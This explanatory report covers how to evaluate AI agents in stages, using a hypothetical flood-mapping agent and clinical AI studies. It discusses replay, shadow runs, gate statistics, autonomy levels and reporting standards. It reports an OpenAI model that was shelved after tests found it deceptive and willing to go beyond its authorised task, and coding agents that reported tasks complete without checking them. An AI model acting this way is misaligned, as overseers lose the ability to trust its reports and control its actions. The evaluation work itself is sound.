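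As with published test questions, the model's training data may cover the flood, or the model may find the analysts' map online. The safest choice is an event that happened after the model's training data ends, and the service should block web pages published after the original request.

The service should also filter images by the time they reached analysts, not the time they were taken. A satellite may photograph the valley at 06:00, but the image may not reach analysts until 09:00. If the replay filtered by the time the image was taken, the agent would have it three hours earlier than the people it is compared with.

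Replay also can't show what would have happened if the agent had done something new. The agent might reasonably ask the caller which bridge collapsed, or request another satellite pass, but the archive contains no answer to either.

### Shadow runs and warnings that nobody sees

A shadow run avoids testing the model on events it has already seen, because the outcomes don't exist yet. Ahn argues that clinical agents need silent trials of this kind before they can influence care. Penda ran one alongside live use from January to April 2025. Half of its clinicians received AI Consult's alerts, while for the other half the tool ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. A green light meant no concern, yellow was advisory, and red required the clinician to acknowledge the problem before continuing.

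The clinicians who couldn't see the alerts served as a control group. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so showing clinicians the alerts had changed little. Penda then improved the software, appointed colleagues to coach users and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% in the control group. A shadow run alone would have recorded the same alerts but wouldn't have shown that clinicians would ignore many of them.

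Korom and colleagues also checked the alerts against ratings from independent physicians, who found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where the last treatment alert was red, 54.0% where it was yellow and 33.6% where it was green. The colours were therefore informative, but a green alert was far from a guarantee of error-free treatment. For the choice of diagnostic tests, the error rate did not vary with alert colour.

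Shadow runs also raise an ethical problem. One patient in the silent group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after AI Consult had raised several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. The reviewers judged that the alerts might have prevented the death if the clinician had seen and followed them. That is uncertain, because clinicians who saw red alerts often left them unresolved. Before a shadow run, an emergency service should still decide who, if anyone, will watch the output and when that person may intervene. If the flood agent spots people on a roof and the analysts have missed them, someone should be allowed to act, even though that ends the shadow run for that case.

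### Supervised use at Penda

In supervised use, a person reviews the output before anyone acts on it, but seeing the output may sway the reviewer's judgement. An analyst who starts from the flood agent's map may correct its outline without noticing that a village is missing. A low rejection rate could therefore mean that the maps are good or that the analysts accept them too readily. To find out which, the service can ask analysts to draw their own maps for a random sample of requests before seeing the agent's, then compare the two.

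Penda's clinicians more often had the opposite problem of disregarding advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when clinicians were using an earlier version of the tool. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits. Disregarding the advice was sometimes the safer choice, as the physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits.

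Penda's own quality team had audited 99 outputs from the early version and found none harmful. If the true rate were 7.8%, a random sample of 99 would contain no harmful outputs only about three times in 10,000. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. Probably the two groups of reviewers applied different standards, or the tool's performance had changed. A service that sees "no unsafe outputs" in a small audit should ask who rated the outputs and what they counted as unsafe.

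The 2025 study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. In the main period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

These figures may overstate the improvement in care, because the physicians could judge only what clinicians had written. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. If a clinician explained a treatment to the patient but didn't record it, the physicians could count that as an omission. The coaching also mattered. In the first month, before coaching began, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been due to chance.

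About a week after their visit, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it, a difference that could also be due to chance. More than 60% of patients gave no answer. Whether patients later sought care elsewhere was also a poor measure of quality, because they were less likely to do so when they had received inappropriate medicine. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

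### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients benefited. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

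| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went into hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The adjustment mattered because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 585 of 675 patients saw a clinician without the tool. The adjusted result was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. The tool might have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one more.

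The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Expert reviewers again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the group with the tool. Any improvement in decisions may not have shown up in outcomes because many primary care patients recover anyway and 14 days is too short to see some effects. The control group may also have already learned from the tool, since the trial began four days after the earlier study ended and used most of the same clinics.

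The evidence on harm is reassuring but limited. Independent reviewers attributed none of the six deaths or 27 hospital admissions to AI Consult. However, experts who examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts rated 42 as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the experts judged that 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Agweyu and colleagues note that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as death.

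Supervised use can cause harm through the software as well as bad advice. In the earlier study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had raised red alerts recommending oxygen. The clinician had access to the tool, but red alerts were not yet reliably visible, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. An emergency service should therefore check both that the flood agent's warnings are right and that its coordinators receive them.

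### AMIE with real patients

The AMIE study combined supervised use with a shadow run. From April to November 2025, 100 patients described their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. The patients and their doctors could see AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, but its plans for tests and treatment went into a log that neither group saw, so the researchers could evaluate the plans without exposing patients to them.

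A physician watched every chat and could stop it if there was a risk of harm, if the chat caused serious distress or if the patient asked. No physician had to stop a chat, but with 100 patients, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. Physicians commented during chats three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care and once to correct a date. A clinic that removed the supervisor would lose this kind of help as well as the ability to stop a chat.

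The patients were also easier to serve than the clinic's usual mix. They had to have English as their main language, a single complaint and a computer, not just a phone, and they were younger than the clinic's other urgent-care patients. A safety record from this group wouldn't necessarily hold for an older patient typing on a phone.

Eight weeks later, physicians used the medical records to establish the final diagnosis for 98 patients. AMIE had listed that diagnosis first for 56% of them, in its top three for 75%, and somewhere in its list of up to seven for 90%. Three evaluators compared the doctors' and AMIE's work without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money.

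Supervised use complicates these comparisons because the doctors had received AMIE's list before they examined the patient, which may have influenced their diagnoses. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and in many of these cases it was only the doctor's opinion. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these 52 patients, possibly because their illnesses were simpler or because AMIE had influenced the diagnoses it was marked against. For the same reason, the study didn't compare AMIE with doctors working alone. AMIE can't have influenced every diagnosis, because in 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors returned, they reported not having had a chance to read its transcript or summary.

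The study had no comparison group without AMIE, so it can't show whether the chats improved anyone's health. The researchers also changed the model after 50 patients, so the results combine two versions of the system. The study is good evidence that such a conversation is feasible with a physician watching, but it provides little evidence about what would happen without a physician watching.

### When people do worse than the model alone

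An Oxford experiment shows why evaluators need to test people and the model together. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario, name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

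When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively. These participants were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. First, participants left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Across the whole experiment, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66–73% of conversations, well below their score when working alone. Second, participants often failed to use the correct suggestions they received. Only 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were right, and participants'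 final lists were only slightly better, at 38.7%, so they evidently found it hard to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

Tests without human participants didn't predict these failures. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. Simulated users got better and less varied results than the real participants, and the two sets of results were only weakly related.

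The participants weren't ill, and someone with a sudden, severe headache might describe it differently from someone reading about it. The participants were also members of the public, whereas flood coordinators are trained to weigh incomplete reports. Newer models may also ask better questions. But the emergency service can test for the same problem before live use. During a replay, it could give the flood agent to half of a group of coordinators, let the others work as usual, and compare their decisions. This would show whether the agent helps coordinators decide, which can't be judged from the agent's score alone.

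The US National Institute of Standards and Technology takes a similar view in ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme it launched in 2024. ARIA examines the same application in three ways. Model testing checks whether it can do what its developer intends, red-teaming tries to make it break its rules, and field testing studies what happens when people use it for ordinary tasks. Because all three cover one application, evaluators can see which faults appear only when people use it. The first pilot used harmless scenarios, including a meal planner and an assistant that had to discuss television series without giving away the plot. Such scenarios are a sensible way to try out the method, but people might respond very differently to advice about a recipe than to advice about where to send a boat.

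## Setting the gates between stages

After each of these stages, the emergency service has to decide whether the results are good enough for the flood agent to go further. It might promote an unfit agent, which is a false pass, or hold back a fit one. A stricter gate makes false passes rarer but holds back more fit agents. Published schemes often don't specify how strict a gate should be. For example, the five-step protocol for satellite agents lists what to measure at each step but lets each service set its own pass marks.

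### Averages and minimum requirements

A gate can require a minimum average across several scores or a minimum on each one. A high average can hide a dangerous fault, as with the two damage maps scored earlier.

Averaging scores makes sense when a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. A slightly slower agent that draws clearer maps may be just as useful overall. But strengths elsewhere can't make up for a serious harm. Measuring one valley precisely doesn't help people in a village that the agent wrongly showed as dry, so the service should set a separate minimum standard for errors like that.

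Minimums can also exclude fit agents. An agent with a 95% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements will meet all ten only about 60% of the time. The service should therefore set minimums for only a few criteria, those where an error could seriously hurt someone, and average the scores on the rest.

In September 2026, poor results on a few safety tests stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) reports that researchers raised concerns during internal testing. According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026), the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised task and honestly reported what it had done. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI's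 head of safety systems describes high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back.

OpenAI had described its Astra model as state of the art in areas such as software engineering and science, so an average over all its tests might well have hidden these two results. The case shows that pre-release tests can stop the release of a model that a company wanted to sell. We can't tell from it whether the threshold was right, because nobody will see how the model would have behaved in public use.

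Comparing a new model with the previous one is convenient when nobody knows what rate of deception would be acceptable, but if the previous model was too deceptive, a new one can match it and still be too deceptive. A release gate also can't prevent harm that occurs earlier, while a company's own staff use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

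### How many clean cases are enough

A gate for a serious error often takes the form "no such error in *n* cases". To interpret a clean result, let *p* be the agent's true rate of serious errors. If the cases are independent, the probability of seeing none in *n* cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

As *p* rises, a clean result becomes less likely. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

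(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. By this rule, 100 supervised AMIE chats without a stop are still compatible with a stop rate of about 3%.

| Clean cases | Bound by the rule of three | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

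After 20 floods without a serious error, the service still can't rule out that the agent gives dangerous advice in one flood out of seven. An agent with a higher rate would make at least one serious error in 20 floods more than 95% of the time. This bound doesn't mean that the agent probably errs that often.

If the agent makes one serious error in the 300 cases, the bound rises to about 1.6%. To get it back to 1%, the service would need 473 cases in total with no further errors.

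The calculation treats the cases as independent, but 300 requests from the same flood share the same weather, satellites and river, so they provide less information than 300 requests from different floods. The cases must also include conditions in which the agent could make the error. Three hundred cloudless scenes would not test whether it marks cloud-covered villages as dry.

Retesting also weakens a gate. An agent that makes a serious error in 5% of cases has a 36% chance of completing 20 cases without one. If its developer can try three times with fresh cases, the chance of at least one clean result rises to 74%. The service should therefore count every attempt, including those before a minor repair, and report them together.

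A strict gate will also stop some good agents. If a gate requires 300 cases without a serious error, an agent that makes one such error per 1,000 cases would fail it about 26% of the time.

### Two gates in a row

Even a fairly accurate gate can leave many unfit agents among those that pass. Suppose 100 agents enter the evaluation and 30 are fit for the job. Each gate passes 90% of fit agents and 20% of unfit ones.

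| | Fit | Unfit | Share fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| After the first gate | 27 | 14 | 66% |
| After the second gate, with independent errors | 24.3 | 2.8 | 90% |
| After the second gate, with identical errors | 27 | 14 | 66% |

After one gate, about one unfit agent remains for every two fit ones. A second gate greatly improves this ratio if its errors are independent of the first gate's. If both gates make exactly the same errors, the second removes no more agents, but the service still pays for it and can still report that the agents "passed two stages".

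Real gates probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that an unfit agent that passed the first gate has a 60% chance of passing the second, instead of 20%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the two gates' verdicts on unfit agents. If fit agents still pass 90% of the time, 8.4 unfit agents remain alongside 24.3 fit ones. The second gate then raises the share of fit agents to 74%, only about a third of the improvement that independent errors would give.

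The starting mix matters too. If just five of the 100 agents were fit, two independent gates would leave about as many unfit agents as fit ones. The general rule uses odds, meaning the number of fit agents divided by the number of unfit ones:

odds after the gate = odds before × (pass rate of fit agents ÷ pass rate of unfit agents)

Here each independent gate multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5.

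Similar graders at successive stages can easily make the same errors. If one language model scores the flood agent's maps at the rubric stage and then screens the agent's advice before the panel sees it, any factual error built into that model affects both gates. Changing the prompt may not help. Two different models can also miss the same errors if both check only the finished map and not the satellite image. Human panels can repeat the model grader's errors too if the organisers give them its report before they vote.

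Developers can make the overlap worse by tuning an agent until the first grader approves it. Some of the agents that pass will have learned to satisfy that grader without doing better work, and a similar second grader will probably approve them too.

Successive gates should therefore use different evidence where possible. For the flood agent, a program could rerun the measurement, a model could check the map against the written criteria, and an analyst could inspect the original image. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes testing for deception and similar behaviour with a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It acknowledges that each method has limitations.

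The service can measure how much the graders' errors overlap by planting known faults. Suppose it makes 100 faulty maps, and each grader passes 20 of them. The two graders look equally good separately, but the second one's value depends on how many faulty maps both passed. If their errors are independent, the expected number is four. If the number is 15, the second grader is adding little.

Chains that escalate only suspicious cases have a different weakness, which is that a dangerous case the first model classifies as harmless may never be checked again. Zabolotnii and colleagues propose a chain of this kind for clinical work, in which cheaper models screen cases first, stronger models examine the doubtful ones, and people review whatever remains unresolved. This spares reviewers many false alarms, but some dangerous cases may be missed. Having a person review a random sample of the apparently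 harmless cases would show how often that happens.

### What passing allows an agent to do

Passing a gate should change what the agent may do. Scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. For language-model agents, it adopts five levels from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define each level by the user's role:

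| Level | User's role | What it would mean for the flood agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who directs the work and asks for help when needed | An analyst requests a scene and decides what to do with it |
| 2 | Collaborator, who shares the planning and the work | The analyst maps the town while the agent maps the farmland, and she can take over its part |
| 3 | Consultant, who gives advice while the agent leads | The agent drafts the whole map and asks which districts matter most |
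| 4 | Approver, who steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission | The agent finishes the map and asks before sending it |
| 5 | Observer, who can only watch and switch the agent off | The agent sends maps straight to rescue teams |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A very capable agent can still work at level 1, and a weak one can safely run alone on a simple, well-defined job. After passing a gate, the service may therefore raise the level, but it does not have to. Feng and colleagues consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes expert work and level 4 to large numbers of low-stakes decisions. They worry that users at level 4 will approve everything without looking.

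They also sketch a test for choosing the level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a set success rate, testers repeat the tasks with approvals, then with advice, and so on until it does. The least help it needs determines its level. This is a sensible way to find out where human involvement helps, but the result depends heavily on the success rate testers choose. With a rate of 90%, an agent could qualify for level 5 while failing one task in ten, and the test counts a badly worded caption the same as a missed village.

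Zabolotnii and colleagues describe three levels for clinical systems. At the first, the system only monitors and raises alerts. At the second, it makes recommendations that people review. At the third, it takes a limited direct part in clearly defined tasks under continued supervision. They require "sufficient confirmation of reliability" for the second level and convincing evidence of safe, stable behaviour for the third, but a hospital would still have to set numerical thresholds for both.

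*Soei* (Khan and Kumar, 2026) proposes more specific gates for coding agents. Before agents may build on one another's work with people checking only samples, at least 95% of the tasks they report as complete must have independent evidence of completion. In 45 real sessions from one developer, only 42.2% of the tasks that an agent marked complete after editing code had been checked between the edit and the report. This figure is rough because the software that measured it counted checks that the code failed and missed some other checks. It still suggests that current practice falls far short of the proposed gate, which nobody has tested yet.

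### A worked promotion rule

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), a proposal from the company Pheo, gives the most explicit rule. It grants autonomy separately for each skill. An agent first observes, then drafts in isolation, then drafts work that a person must approve before it takes effect, and finally works independently under monitoring. The flood agent could therefore fetch scenes independently while a person still approved every map.

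The move from observing to isolated drafts needs only a person's authorisation. For each later promotion, the service divides the agent's output into equal batches and calculates the *correction rate*, the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct. Promotion requires all of the following:

1. The correction rate is lower than it was three batches earlier.
2. The correction rate is no higher than a fixed limit.
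3. If the service has a validated quality scorer, a set share of the batch reaches the scorer's pass mark.
4. A named person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

Suppose the service uses batches of 50 maps and limits the correction rate to 8%. Analysts correct 12 maps in the first batch, then nine, seven and three in the next three. The correction rate has fallen from 24% to 6%, which meets the first two conditions. If 46 of the latest 50 maps reach the pass mark and the service requires 45, the agent also meets the third, and the head of mapping can decide whether to promote it.

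Under the first condition, an agent that needed no corrections in any batch could never be promoted, because its rate can't fall below zero. An agent can also appear to improve by chance. If its true correction rate stays at 10%, there is a more than 40% chance that its latest batch of 50 will need fewer corrections than the one three batches earlier. The service could drop this condition for any agent that stays below the limit for several batches.

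A correction rate also gives the same weight to a misspelt street name and a missed village. The service therefore needs to count serious errors separately. It also needs to count them over a much longer period, because 50 maps without a serious error only put the upper bound on the serious-error rate at about 6%.

Weber and Taneja also warn that in any supervised use, few corrections may mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They recommend planting known errors from time to time. If an analyst catches only half of the planted errors, and these are about as hard to spot as real ones, her three corrections in 50 maps probably mean that about six maps were faulty. The true rate would then be about 12%, and the agent shouldn't have been promoted.

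The company's pilot was small, with 40 to 60 prompts for each condition, and didn't test the promotion rule. A language model did the marking. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system turned an expert's material into guidance for the agent. When the researchers switched to an unfamiliar topic, the average slipped to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear, realistic next step fell to 0.770. A minimum of 0.8 on every criterion would have caught that drop, which a gate of 0.9 on the average would have missed.

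### When evidence expires

Test results describe a particular agent doing particular work, and they stop being a good guide when either changes. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separately requires that the evidence still be valid and that it apply to current circumstances. For example, sound test results from calm markets don't justify letting a trading agent trade alone during a crash. Its authority should shrink even though the agent hasn't changed. Shajari tested software for this only in simulated trading scenarios.

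For the flood agent, the service could plan its retests like this:

| What changes | Evidence now in doubt | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Everything, including abstention and advice | All stages, starting with the cheapest |
| A tool or data source | Tool calls, and any later results that relied on them | Tool tests and a sample of past floods |
| The mix of cases | Accuracy and error rates for the new work | Cases of the new kind |
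| The reviewers | Correction rates | Planted faults |

Changes in the mix of cases are easy to overlook. Suppose the agent has completed 300 cases without a serious error, but only 12 of them were coastal floods. If a storm surge hits, the 95% upper bound on its serious error rate is about 22%, compared with 1% across all 300 cases.

Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may work. A certificate lapses if the model, its tools or its environment changes, although renewal can be quicker after a minor update. Some developers also set review dates. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities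 or new integrations increase the risk. Review dates help catch changes that nobody noticed, but six months is too long to wait after a known change of model.

### Why demotion should be quicker

Under Weber and Taneja's rules, an agent automatically loses a level if its correction rate rises above a limit or the system becomes too uncertain about unfamiliar input. To regain the level, the agent must meet all the conditions again, and a person must authorise the agent again. Khan and Kumar would likewise demote a coding agent if a model upgrade made it hand back more unchecked work.

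One reason for the difference is that a wrongly demoted agent creates extra work for analysts until somebody restores it, while a wrongly trusted one may send a boat to the wrong village. Another is that a serious error is much stronger evidence about an agent than a success. Suppose an acceptable agent makes a serious error once in 1,000 cases and an unacceptable one does so once in 20. The unacceptable agent is 50 times as likely to produce a serious error, but the acceptable one is only about 1.05 times as likely to produce a clean case. It therefore takes about 78 clean cases to outweigh one serious error as evidence.

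Minor corrections are different, because their number varies by chance. If an agent's true correction rate is 8% and the service demotes it whenever the rate in a batch of 50 exceeds 10%, about one batch in five will trigger a demotion even though the agent has not got worse. With a limit of 20%, that would happen in about one batch in 600. The service could therefore suspend the agent after one serious error but allow a wide margin for minor ones.

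Demotion also has to take effect in time to stop actions already in the queue. In Shajari's example, the system approves a trade and queues it, and then the agent's limit is cut. Software that checks permission only at approval would still carry out the trade. If the flood agent loses its right to send maps at 02:05, the service must also stop the map queued at 02:00.

Suspending an agent in the middle of a flood can do harm if nobody is free to take over its work. The service should decide beforehand which tasks a suspended agent would keep. For instance, it might still fetch scenes and draft maps, with an analyst approving each map. The service should check that it has enough analysts on call to do that.

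### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

Critics can fairly object that a gate of 98 correct scenes out of 100 has no special justification. An agent that gets 97 may be just as good as one that gets 98, and collecting enough cases to tell them apart is expensive. Strict gates also delay useful agents, which matters to a service with too few analysts.

The usual reply is that the threshold should follow from the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *H* be the harm from using an unfit agent and *L* the loss from holding back a fit one. Using an agent is worthwhile on average if:

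odds that it is fit > H ÷ L

In the earlier example, the odds that an agent that passes is fit are 27 to 14, or 1.9, after one gate and 8.7 after two independent ones. If using an unfit agent does five times as much harm as holding back a fit one, the service needs two gates. If it does 20 times as much harm, the service needs a third independent gate, which would raise the odds to 39. The third gate would also stop another 2.4 fit agents on average, leaving about 22 of the original 30.

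This only partly answers the charge of arbitrariness, because somebody still has to decide how bad it is to miss a village compared with a month's delay. The people deciding may also have a stake in the answer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently" reduced the risks. An internal group advises on the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee. Writing down the threshold before the results arrive at least makes it obvious when somebody changes it.

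The service doesn't need exact values for *H* and *L* either. If its staff's estimates of *H* range from five to 30 times *L*, they can still agree that one gate is too few and three independent gates are enough, so they only need to decide whether to stop at two. For an agent just below the threshold, they can collect more cases before deciding.

The panel's workload is harder to avoid. If three coordinators each reviewed 300 rescue plans at an hour per plan, the panel would need 900 hours. A service that can't spare that much time could use a program to check for the most dangerous errors, and reserve the panel for questions that need judgement. If the evidence is still insufficient, the service can keep a coordinator in charge of every decision and let the agent fetch scenes and draft maps.

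## Reporting the stages and deciding how far to rely on the agent

A coordinator who gets the flood agent's advice won't have watched any of its tests. She and the service that bought the agent have to judge it from a written report, and such reports often leave out details needed to check their claims.

### What a reader needs to check

The report should give each gate and the date the service fixed it, because anyone who sets a pass mark after seeing the results can make any agent pass. It should also give the number of versions that entered and left each stage. Suppose a developer submits 12 versions of an agent, each of which would solve 88% of tasks in the long run, and the gate is 90% on a test of 200 tasks. Each version has about a 22% chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 95%, and a report on that version alone would make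 it look better than it is.

The reader also needs to know the exact model, its tools, its instructions and how its answers were graded. On OpenEarthAgent, one of the satellite benchmarks that Angelidis and colleagues re-analysed, the same model answered 8.4% of questions correctly with a minimal description of its tools and 45.3% with the full description. A more lenient model grader raised scores on that benchmark by up to about 15 points, although the ranking stayed the same.

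The report should also cover the number of runs per task, who the experts were and how far they agreed, serious errors, cost, and any changes to the agent between stages. Developers can easily leave out changes that seem minor. But if a developer replaces the flood agent's water-measuring tool after the panel has met, the panel's verdict applies only to the earlier version of the agent.

All of this fits on one page, as in this specimen for an invented agent:

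| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Flood agent 3.2, running model M-4 (release of 9 January 2026) with six tools. An annex lists the tool versions and full instructions |
| Proposed use | Drafting maps and rescue advice for river floods, with a coordinator approving everything |
| Gates | Fixed on 2 February 2026, before the first test, and unchanged since |
| Testers | A university ran the panel, and the emergency service ran the other stages |
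| Experts | Five coordinators with 8 to 21 years' experience and no link to the developer. Average kappa between pairs: 0.45 |
| Changes | New water-measuring tool after the panel stage. The agent passed the tool tests again, but the university did not repeat the panel |
| Not tested | Coastal floods, and nights with more than 40 requests an hour |

| Stage | Gate | Versions in → out | Cases | Result | Serious errors | Cost |
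|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool tests | At least 90%, both for pass^5 and for declining unanswerable requests | 12 → 5 | 250 tasks, five runs each | 93% and 92% | 2 in 1,250 runs | $1,500 |
| Damage maps | Average of 80 points, and no cloud-covered village shown as dry | 5 → 3 | 60 maps | 86 points | 0 in 60 maps | $3,000 |
| Panel | Approval rate no more than 5 points below the coordinators' | 3 → 1 | 40 invented floods | Panel approved 31 of the agent's plans and 32 of the coordinators' | 1 in 40 plans (coordinators: also 1) | $15,000 |
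| Replay | At least 90% of houses labelled correctly | 1 → 1 | 30 past floods | 93% | 1 in 30 floods | $4,000 |
| Shadow run | At most one serious error in 40 floods | 1 → undecided | 8 floods so far | Undecided | 0 in 8 floods | $9,000 so far |

Here a serious error is one that could have left people without rescue if anyone had acted on it.

The page gives readers enough information to question the results. The agent seems nearly as good as the coordinators, but 40 plans from each are too few to be sure. If the plans are independent, the agent's true approval rate could be anywhere from about 20 points below the coordinators' to 15 points above it. The observed gap met the gate, but the service can't tell whether the real gap is under five points. The panel also judged the agent before the agent had its new tool.

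### How far practice falls short

Few published tests would provide enough information to fill in such a page. Of the twelve satellite and map benchmarks in the audit by Angelidis and colleagues, only one repeated its runs and only three gave costs in money. Three included unanswerable tasks, and none measured calibration. The twelve were a selection, so the proportions may differ across the field.

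Leaving out cost can badly mislead a buyer. On Geo-OLM, agent frameworks that all ran GPT-4o differed twentyfold in cost for the same amount of correct work. On GeoNatureAgent, DeepSeek V3.2 reached 93% of the best model's accuracy at about one-eleventh of the cost ($1.05 versus $11.84 for a full run of the benchmark). A service that saw only the accuracy figures would choose the expensive model and might have no money left for a second check on each map.

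GeoNatureAgent is the only benchmark with repeated runs, but even its results are hard to interpret. The paper reports Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy as 48.0 ± 3.3 without defining the 3.3. If it is the standard deviation of the three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 8 points either side. The paper also doesn't give the number of unsolvable tasks.

Evaluations of agents also tend to neglect the people who use them. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) cites a review of 84 papers from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 83% reported capability measures, 30% considered human or economic factors, and only 15% considered technical and human factors together.

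Few studies of healthcare agents test them in live care, even though doctors are used to clinical trials. In their survey of 223 such studies, Xu and colleagues counted 103 that relied mainly on benchmarks, 38 that used simulations and 30 that used past clinical data. Only six were pilots in live use, and another six were prospective studies with real patients. These figures add up to 183, so at least 40 studies have no category. Among the rest, about one in 15 tested an agent in live care.

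The survey also describes how clinicians took part. In studies of diagnosis, researchers compared agents' answers with experts' answers or with guidelines. In studies of medical notes, clinicians signed off on drafts and researchers tracked their corrections. For hospital administration and biomedical research, Xu and colleagues found only "limited evidence" of clinicians' involvement. They don't say how many studies in each field involved clinicians, so a reader can't tell whether expert review is common or rare.

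Safety reporting is weak even where clinicians took part. The safety measures listed for diagnosis are adherence to guidelines and accuracy compared with an expert panel. Both measure average quality, so an agent could score well on them while occasionally missing a fatal condition. Mental health is a partial exception, because some studies check whether the agent calls for help in a crisis.

### What the reporting standards cover

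Existing standards would fill some of these gaps. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out DECIDE-AI, a checklist for the first small studies in which an AI system influences real care. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones, and 151 experts from 18 countries helped to develop it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. It covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemicals or biological agents. Reed and two co-authors (2025) have used it to assess the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

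Neither checklist covers every item in the specimen:

| Item | DECIDE-AI | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions fixed in advance | Study protocol and registration | Results that would disprove the conclusions, and whether the developer registered them in advance |
| Versions entering and leaving each stage | No item | No item |
| Exact system | Version of the whole system | Version of the model, and how testers prompted it |
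| Runs per task | No item | Number of runs and uncertainty |
| Experts | How the study recruited and trained its users | Who graded the answers and how far they agreed |
| Harms | Errors, their causes and any harm to patients | No item for harm in live use |
| Cost | No item | No item |
| Changes to the system | Changes during the study, with dates and effects | No item |

DECIDE-AI covers harm much better because it deals with live use. STREAM has two items that would also be valuable at a gate: developers should state how long they had to interpret the results before release, and describe any notable disagreements about what the results meant. If a service learns that the testers had two days, or that one of them objected, it can ask further questions.

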